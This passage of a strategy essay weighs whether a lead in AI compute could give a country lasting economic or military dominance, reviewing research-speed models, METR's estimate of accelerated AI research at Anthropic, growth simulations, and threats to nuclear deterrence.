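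AI Futures Project expects experiments to be a tight bottleneck. It models AI that increases research talent a thousandfold, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold. It concludes that China's two- to fourfold advantage in talent would make very little difference.

That conclusion is hasty. If research speed grows as a constant power of talent, the 25-fold figure implies an exponent of about 0.47, and four times the talent would make research 1.9 times as fast. Parrack expects the same speedup from 3.5 times the compute. A large advantage in talent could therefore matter a lot while people do the research, but it would stop mattering once AI researchers greatly outnumbered them.

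Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the compute bottleneck from how much compute and research labour AI companies buy. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the two can replace each other. When researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more compute.

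The data cover OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per person. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

They then repeat the calculation, measuring compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, since that may be what matters. Each of these experiments required more compute as models grew. On this measure σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

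Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's conclusion that most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments. The higher estimate drops to 1.49, with a margin of error that easily includes 1, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

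Much depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a developer can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable methods save more compute at larger scales, which suggests that such predictions will sometimes fail.

The speed advantage of the compute-rich may be much the same whether or not experiments are the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu assume that doubling both compute and labour doubles research effort, whatever σ is. Once AI does nearly all the labour, a leader with 3.5 times its rival's chips has 3.5 times the compute and labour, and so 3.5 times the research effort before the penalty for parallel work.

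If experiments are the bottleneck, a follower can't easily make up for having fewer chips by hiring better researchers or running copies of a stolen model. The leader keeps a moderate advantage for as long as it has more chips, but it probably can't keep pulling further ahead. Whitfill and Wu find that explosive growth would require φ to be above 1 in this case, which they consider fairly implausible because even a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

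If labour can replace experiments, an intelligence explosion is more plausible, and the leader could reach it first. But the follower would also have more ways to compensate for having fewer chips, such as hiring more people while human labour still matters, or finding a method that runs more AI researchers per chip. The lead might therefore become overwhelming, or the follower might erase it with one good idea. If experiments remain a bottleneck, the lead is more likely to last but stay limited.

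There is an exception if the pace of improvement in methods depends on the number of experiments relative to the size of the best models. A leader that uses nine times the chips to train models nine times as large gets no more experiments by that measure than the follower, so its methods improve no faster, although its model is bigger.

### Faster research at Anthropic, and perhaps at Google

The most detailed evidence of a feedback loop so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

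Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, possibly because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make later progress look faster than it was.

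METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace of progress has doubled, AI assistance alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. That is much less than the growth in AI's output might suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

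Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's public account was also more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

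METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* but allows that bottlenecks could still appear.

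A doubling of the speed of progress is too small to settle the dispute over experiments. It counts against the extreme case in which extra labour achieves nothing, unless AI helped mainly by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But it is compatible with a tight bottleneck of the kind AI Futures Project describes. Its figures imply an exponent of about 0.47, so a little over four times the research talent would double the speed of progress.

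The doubling also doesn't show that Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers is growing in months. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind, and their research also doubles in speed once their AI is as good as Anthropic's is now. They would still be eight months behind, but those eight months would contain as much progress as 16 used to. They would fall further behind in time only if equally good AI sped up their research less than it sped up Anthropic's, which is what having fewer chips should cause.

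In October, however, Google's safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

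The two statements may not conflict. The News International describes recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can do a lot of this without speeding up the whole process if people are still the slowest part. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have given a more generous account in an interview than the report gave in a safety assessment.

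If Google's October finding and METR's estimate are both right, they are evidence against a simple link between chips and research speed. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than Anthropic, but of the two, only Anthropic has evidence of a large speedup. The companies measured different things, and Google uses many of its chips for other purposes. Still, extra chips seem to give a developer many more useful AI researchers only if its AI is good at research and its organisation can use that AI well.

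## Whether a lead can grow into lasting economic dominance

A country with nine times its rival's AI workers could use them to build factories, robots and more chips as well as to do research. If it used the extra output to add still more AI workers, its economy might keep growing faster than everyone else's until it made up most of the world economy. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) describes this as a route to a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international rules.

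### Why the larger economy might pull away

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them doesn't change. Forethought argues that growth could instead keep speeding up once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

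It describes this kind of growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size drives growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, k is 0.1 and t is in years, the result is:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
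|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 5 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe growth up to some physical limit. The smaller economy follows the same path five years later, reaching size 2 in year 5 and size 100 in year 9.9. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway, the lead in time stays constant while the gap in size grows. If both economies had to stop at size 100, the larger one would be far ahead for about five years and then lose its whole lead, unless it used those years to make the lead permanent.

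### Trade and supply chains

The formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade, so a trading bloc is a better unit than a country. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If everyone got the same AI at once and the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would therefore have to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

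Forethought's essay considers it plausible that the country leading in AI could achieve lasting economic dominance. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the essay calculates that a similar rise would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, because multiplying the US share itself would give 200%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

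A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, for example, the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, as Davidson imagines, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could still outgrow the others. It might also decouple gradually, or threaten to end trade to get a deal that preserves its lead.

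The harm from a sudden break with suppliers depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing. If the break cut output to a third, an economy that doubles every week would recover in 11 days, but one that doubles every year would need 19 months, which is a long time for a government to ask voters to wait. The leader would also have to break with its suppliers before it had replaced them, and they could sell to its rivals in the meantime.

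### Whether copying would keep the others in the race

Davidson finds a third objection much more convincing: followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technology. AI would spread in the same way. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A country that buys robots can also take them apart to learn how they work.

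The leader's own companies would also spread the technology, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are in other countries. German companies, for example, might use American AI to guide their workers in building robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German companies might keep most of the profit. The US government could ban such sales, but American AI companies would then lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese developers.

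Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That might happen if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the leading country. Chips are easier to control than ideas, though Chinese developers' access to rented and smuggled chips suggests that chip controls are also imperfect.

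However, copying may be too slow to matter. Kokotajlo's argument that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research also applies to products. Suppose engineers need two years to take a new machine apart and make their own version. If technology is advancing 100 times as fast as today, their copy will be 200 years out of date, measured at today's pace of progress. But this assumes that people do the copying. If the follower's own AI did the work ten times as fast, copying would take about ten weeks, and the copy would be 20 years out of date. If the leader sold the follower its best AI, copying could speed up about as much as invention. So Kokotajlo's argument applies strongly to countries with no good AI of their own. It applies less to China if China stays only months behind, although a few months could by then bring as much progress as many years do today.

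Kokotajlo also expected a leading project could fund itself with investors' money for about five years without having to sell anything others could copy. That looks less realistic now that frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on compute.

The last objection in Davidson's essay is that part of a winning coalition could later turn on the rest by outgrowing them, as in Bostrom's example of a group that seizes power. Fear of being outgrown next might deter a coalition of countries, unless they shared an ideology or could make binding promises to each other. It would not deter a single country, because its government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

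### Resources that nobody owns yet

A leader could also grow by taking unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources. Other countries would have good reason to resist, but the first country to reach the resources might be able to take nearly all of them.

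Even a share of space resources proportional to a country's output could make its temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once technology hits its limits, the others would catch up and the lead would disappear. But if the country has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, it keeps its lead. In the example above, the leader had only five years before the smaller economy caught up. To keep its lead this way, it would have to build large-scale industry in space within that time, and this assumes that no rival uses force to prevent it.

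### A model with three gaps

Davidson's formula makes the larger economy pull away by assumption, since size is the only thing that affects growth. Sytsma's model for RAND allows a lead to grow or shrink. It follows three gaps between a leader and a follower:

- x, the gap in technology, meaning how good each side's AI is
- z, the gap in deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI does
- h, the gap in the hardware that runs the AI

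Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = φ + λx × x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after some months. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader, and at −0.14 a gap halves in about five years. The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, τ limits deployment.

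The income gap y also depends on capital such as buildings and machines. It equals x + z if investment follows productivity quickly, but starts at only 70% of x + z if investment follows slowly. In the slow case, with x + z at 1, the leader's income would start at about twice the follower's and rise towards 2.7 times.

Combining fast or slow investment with plentiful or scarce hardware gives four cases:

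| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if better AI speeds up AI progress, or if technology and deployment reinforce each other enough | The lead can also grow if the leader's extra income buys enough hardware |
| Slow investment | The same conditions apply, but the income gap appears later | The hardware loop still works, with a delay |

### How two shrinking gaps can widen together

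With plentiful hardware, and once the head start is over, only two short equations matter:

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

Suppose both gaps grow at the same yearly rate s. Then s × x = λx × x + β × z, and s × z = ρ × x + λz × z. Moving the λ terms to the left, multiplying the two equations together and cancelling x × z gives:

(s − λx) × (s − λz) = β × ρ

If both λs are negative, the left side equals λx × λz when s is 0, and it increases with s. So s is positive, and the lead grows, exactly when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. If λx is positive, the lead grows whatever the other values are.

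For example, suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If both gaps start at 0.5, the leader's income is 2.7 times the follower's, and each gap by itself would at first shrink by 0.10 a year. But if β and ρ are both 0.3, the effect of the other gap adds 0.15 a year to each, so both widen.

| β and ρ | Initial change in each gap, per year | Income ratio after 10 years |
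|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.05 | 15 |

With β and ρ at 0.3, the income ratio passes 100 after a little over 15 years. It grows this fast because the gaps are logarithms, so steady percentage growth in a gap makes the ratio grow ever faster. Nothing in the equations limits this growth. Sytsma notes that the lead could settle at a very large but finite size if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

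Scarce hardware slows the leader's deployment but can also protect its lead. With fast investment, the lead grows if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the lead grows when β is above 0.6. The leader earns more, buys more chips and learns more from running its AI on them, which raises its earnings again. The follower may have all the leader's ideas and still be unable to afford the hardware. Of the model's results, this is the closest to a compute lead turning directly into lasting economic dominance.

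### What the simulations assume

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each value uniformly at random from a wide range.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, what the technology gap does by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates of automated AI research |
| λz, the same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | How fast smartphones spread |
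| λh, the same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | How long chip factories and data centres take to build |
| μ, from income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of output |
| β and ρ, between technology and deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, how strongly hardware limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

The range for λx largely determines the outcome. Five-eighths of it is above zero, so the lead was certain to grow in about five-eighths of the simulations. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation, which assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speedup remains after copying. The calculation also seems to confuse λx, which multiplies the existing gap, with the amount the gap grows each year. The two are equal only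 when x is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good.

The ranges for β and ρ also favour growing leads. Where λx is negative, about 86% of possible draws still satisfy the condition under which a lead would grow if hardware were plentiful. So in these simulations, a shortage of hardware is the main reason technology and deployment don't drive each other upwards.

### What the simulations find

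Sytsma counts how often the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. For comparison, American output today is about one and a half times China's.

| Head start | Reached 100-fold, fast investment | Reached 100-fold, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
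| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made an extreme outcome more likely within 20 years but hardly affected whether the lead grew at all, since the lead faded in 20–24% of simulations however long the head start was. In the remaining simulations, the lead was still growing after 20 years but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These leaders also have a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition, although a rival might not notice it for a generation.

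Of the 2,024 simulations that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it through the loop between income and hardware, and only two through technology and deployment alone. About 2,500 of the 4,000 simulations should have had a positive λx, so roughly 78% of those reached 100-fold, compared with about 5% of the rest. The overall figure of about half is therefore a poor guide to how likely dominance is. The 78% is more relevant for readers who are confident that AI progress will feed on itself, and the 5% for those who doubt it.

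In Sytsma's summary of the results, self-reinforcing technology also shortens the median time to a 100-fold gap, from about 14.5 years to about 10. Some simulations with self-reinforcing technology took only three years.

### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then reran the simulations in which the income gap had reached 100-fold, but had the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", it limits where the leader can sell and use its AI, for example through standards and purchasing rules. The table shows the share of these reruns in which each response kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

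| Response | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The poor results against self-reinforcing technology are partly due to how Sytsma set up the test. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, which makes little difference when λx can be as high as 0.5. The much better results in the last column come from only about 80 simulations.

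Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the cases with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early. It fits the other cases less well, because strong denial worked about equally well there across a range of early starting points, while tripling the response's strength raised its success rate from 30% to 93%.

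A follower may also be unable to carry out full-stack denial, because it can withhold only what the leader needs and can't make. The United States does something similar to China now, but in the model the poorer side does it to the richer one. If the United States led, the countries with the most to withhold would be its own suppliers, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, rather than China.

### If AI can't replace all human labour

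The main model assumes that AI can do everything a worker can do, so a country can replace scarce people with AI without limit. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption. Effective labour per person, L, becomes:

L = (1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1) / σ

A is the amount of AI labour per human worker. The elasticity σ measures how easily AI replaces people, just as it measured how easily compute replaces researchers in Whitfill and Wu's work. Suppose the leader's AI does the work of 100 extra people for each human worker, and the follower's does the work of 10.

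| How easily AI replaces people | Leader's effective labour relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| Perfectly (σ is infinite) | 9.2 times |
| Fairly easily (σ = 2) | 7.0 times |
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.09 times |

Sytsma finds that imperfect replacement doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage, and that it matters less as AI comes to do most of the work. The first two rows are consistent with this, but the second part is true only when σ is above 1. When σ is 0.5, human work is essential, and ten times as much AI gives the leader only 9% more effective labour. Adding even more AI would hardly help, but the leader could still pull ahead through better technology, which in the model also makes people more productive.

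As in research, the value of a large compute lead depends heavily on how much necessary work only people can do. That includes physical work, which needs robots as well as chips, and jobs that the law reserves for people. Davidson's argument has the same weakness, since it requires machines to do both mental and physical work.

### Adoption against invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a different account of how technology makes countries powerful. He argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most benefits the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues discuss the argument in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), and Ding replies.

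Germany made the great discoveries in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States used basic chemical processes and machine tools in many more industries and became the more productive economy. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers faster. Ding attributes the difference mostly to training. He argues that a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt a new technology to each industry, and that a few brilliant inventors can't replace them.

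One critic, David Kang, thinks Japan never had much chance of overtaking the United States because its population was far smaller. China has four times America's population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer to matching American output than China has. Japan's output peaked at 71% of America's, while China's is now about 65%.

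Daniel Drezner points out that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to raise productivity. If AI is equally slow, followers will have plenty of time to respond, and neither Davidson's argument nor Sytsma's faster simulations will describe the next 20 years. But Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might spread by replicating itself. If AI agents can redesign a factory's software and train its staff, a country needs fewer engineers to adopt AI and more chips to run it. Ding's theory would then favour the country with the most compute, because AI, unlike electricity, could help with its own adoption.

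In Sytsma's model with fast investment, wider adoption can make up for weaker technology, because the two count equally towards income. A country that uses AI half as good as its rival's, but twice as much of it, earns the same income. The simulations don't test this kind of contest, because the follower never starts ahead in any of the three gaps, so they are a poor guide to a future in which the United States has the better models and China uses AI more widely.

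### China's emphasis on adoption

In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer describes Beijing's plan to build AI into every part of Chinese society. He thinks the plan could produce enormous growth but also social unrest. Sytsma thinks China's record of deploying technology and building infrastructure could give it an economic advantage even if it doesn't have the best models.

It is unclear whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. Because China's population is so much larger, it still had about 150 million users to America's 58 million. Counts like these include people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question. A commentary in ThePrint supports Beijing's focus on spreading AI but warns that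 user numbers don't translate into lasting economic value, especially in a market where most services are free.

Ding has long doubted China's ability to spread new technology. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) separated the indicators in a 2020 global index into those for producing innovations and those for spreading them. China's average rank was 13.8 for producing innovations, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for spreading them, compared with America's 26.9. In 2018, more than 85% of American companies used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. These figures are old. Ding also judged Chinese language models to be years behind at the time, and they are now only months behind. China may have improved at adoption as well.

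Using AI heavily takes a lot of chips. If the United States has nine times China's compute and China has 2.6 times as many users, the United States has about 23 times as much compute per user. The real difference is smaller, because American companies also serve customers abroad and Chinese companies rent chips abroad. China can give everybody a chatbot that answers a few questions a day, because that takes little compute, but giving every company thousands of AI workers would be much harder.

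## Whether a lead can grow into military dominance

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country ahead in AI might not need to outgrow everyone else if it could win a war first. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition defeated that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, stealth and night sights, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring a similar advantage.

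The argument needs three premises:

1. Research becomes so fast that a short lead covers decades of weapons development.
2. The leader can build the new weapons in large numbers almost as quickly. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.
3. The follower can't copy the weapons, find a defence or strike first in the time it has.

Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, at least ten times the normal speed. As with Kokotajlo's 30-year lead, the six-to-nine-month lead that Wang estimates for American developers would be enough only if progress were several times faster than that. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in an intelligence explosion even without many new weapons, because the leader could hack a rival's armed forces.

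Production is harder to speed up than research. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and an army must then make thousands of decisions about how to use it. The 1991 Gulf War coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them. Fearon also guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can spot them. Hacking doesn't need factories, and Fearon accepts that a country that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own might gain a great deal, at least for a while.

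The Gulf War also shows that a crushing victory can fall far short of domination. Saddam Hussein's government survived, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons to threaten the coalition's cities.

### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a small, poor country like North Korea would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but can't make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more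 about the outcome.

A leader in AI could still use better conventional weapons to take territory that its opponent cares less about. It could also overpower many countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally willing to fight for them. That would change world politics enormously, but the leader would not have a decisive strategic advantage as long as even one opponent could destroy its cities.

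The question is therefore whether AI could take away an opponent's second-strike ability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who had written about the subject for *Foreign Affairs*, described three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy all of the opponent's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles.

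### Finding every submarine and launcher

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The opponent could respond by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keeping its submarines close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. An attacker that missed a single submarine could face as many as 200 warheads.

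Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could narrow down where each launcher might be, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area. But the defences are cheap. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that a country can hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster, none of which requires good AI.

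An attacker would have to do all of this almost without error. Suppose the opponent has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.991% chance against each. In reality, the failures would be correlated, because one mistake in the AI's training could make it miss a whole class of launchers. Nobody could check these estimates by rehearsing the attack, so a president would have to risk the country's survival on them.

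Some strategists think that an imperfect first strike would still be valuable. The United States has long aimed to limit the damage an opponent could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic specialists reply that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10% would be devastating. Both could be right, because an imperfect first strike might give the leader more bargaining power in a crisis without making it willing to start a nuclear war.

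### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt an opponent's command system, but also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. A hacker would have to stay undetected inside several well-defended networks and couldn't test the attack on the real system. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch missiles automatically if its leaders were dead.

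Missile defence may have to track and hit hundreds of warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and would stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. An imperfect defence could be enough if a first strike had already destroyed most of the missiles, but if five were left and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each, there would still be a 41% chance that at least one got through. An opponent could also avoid missile defences. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of thousands of miles, and a desperate country might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

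### If AI makes weapons cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes the best counterargument. It argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make one affordable by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can defeat any missile defence by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of the leader's interceptors to $100,000, the follower has to spend ten times as much as the leader to keep up.

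The leader could also afford satellites that use radar and lasers to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Missiles that land within a few metres of their targets could destroy silos using much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make political leaders more willing to order one.

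However, the example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, and Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall in price. At that price, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile it stops, so a follower could keep up if it could match the leader's spending. Even a tenfold fall would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut all other spending, including materials and technicians' wages, by 70–80%. AI could achieve some of this by making components cheaper. For example, the star trackers used on satellites can cost over $100,000 each, although their parts may cost only a few thousand.

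Pimpale also assumes that the follower's costs don't fall. That would be true of a country with no good AI, but China is only months behind, and a network of satellites and interceptors takes years to build. If China stayed that close, its engineers would have equally good AI long before the network was finished. They could use it to design cheaper missiles and decoys, although having fewer chips would limit how much of this they could do.

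### How much time the other side has

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive because countries will respond to each new threat to their weapons, as they have for 80 years. But countries don't always respond quickly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were fairly noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy was at times good at tracking them, though never good enough to make a first strike safe. A similar vulnerability could arise if AI improved faster than an opponent could adapt.

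The danger depends partly on what the opponent can see. Thousands of new satellites or interceptors would give it years of warning, but a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing satellite images and intercepted signals would give it none. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, though they expect armed forces to take much longer to trust and adopt a new system than researchers take to build it.

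A false belief that deterrence is failing could be dangerous too. According to a RAND paper described in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), the main nuclear danger of AI is that it could encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. A country that feared for its weapons might build more of them, let junior officers launch them, or prepare to fire at the first warning of an attack, all of which make an accidental war more likely. A LawAI commentary concludes that the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in serious danger if it fails, whoever wins.

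### Coalitions against the leader

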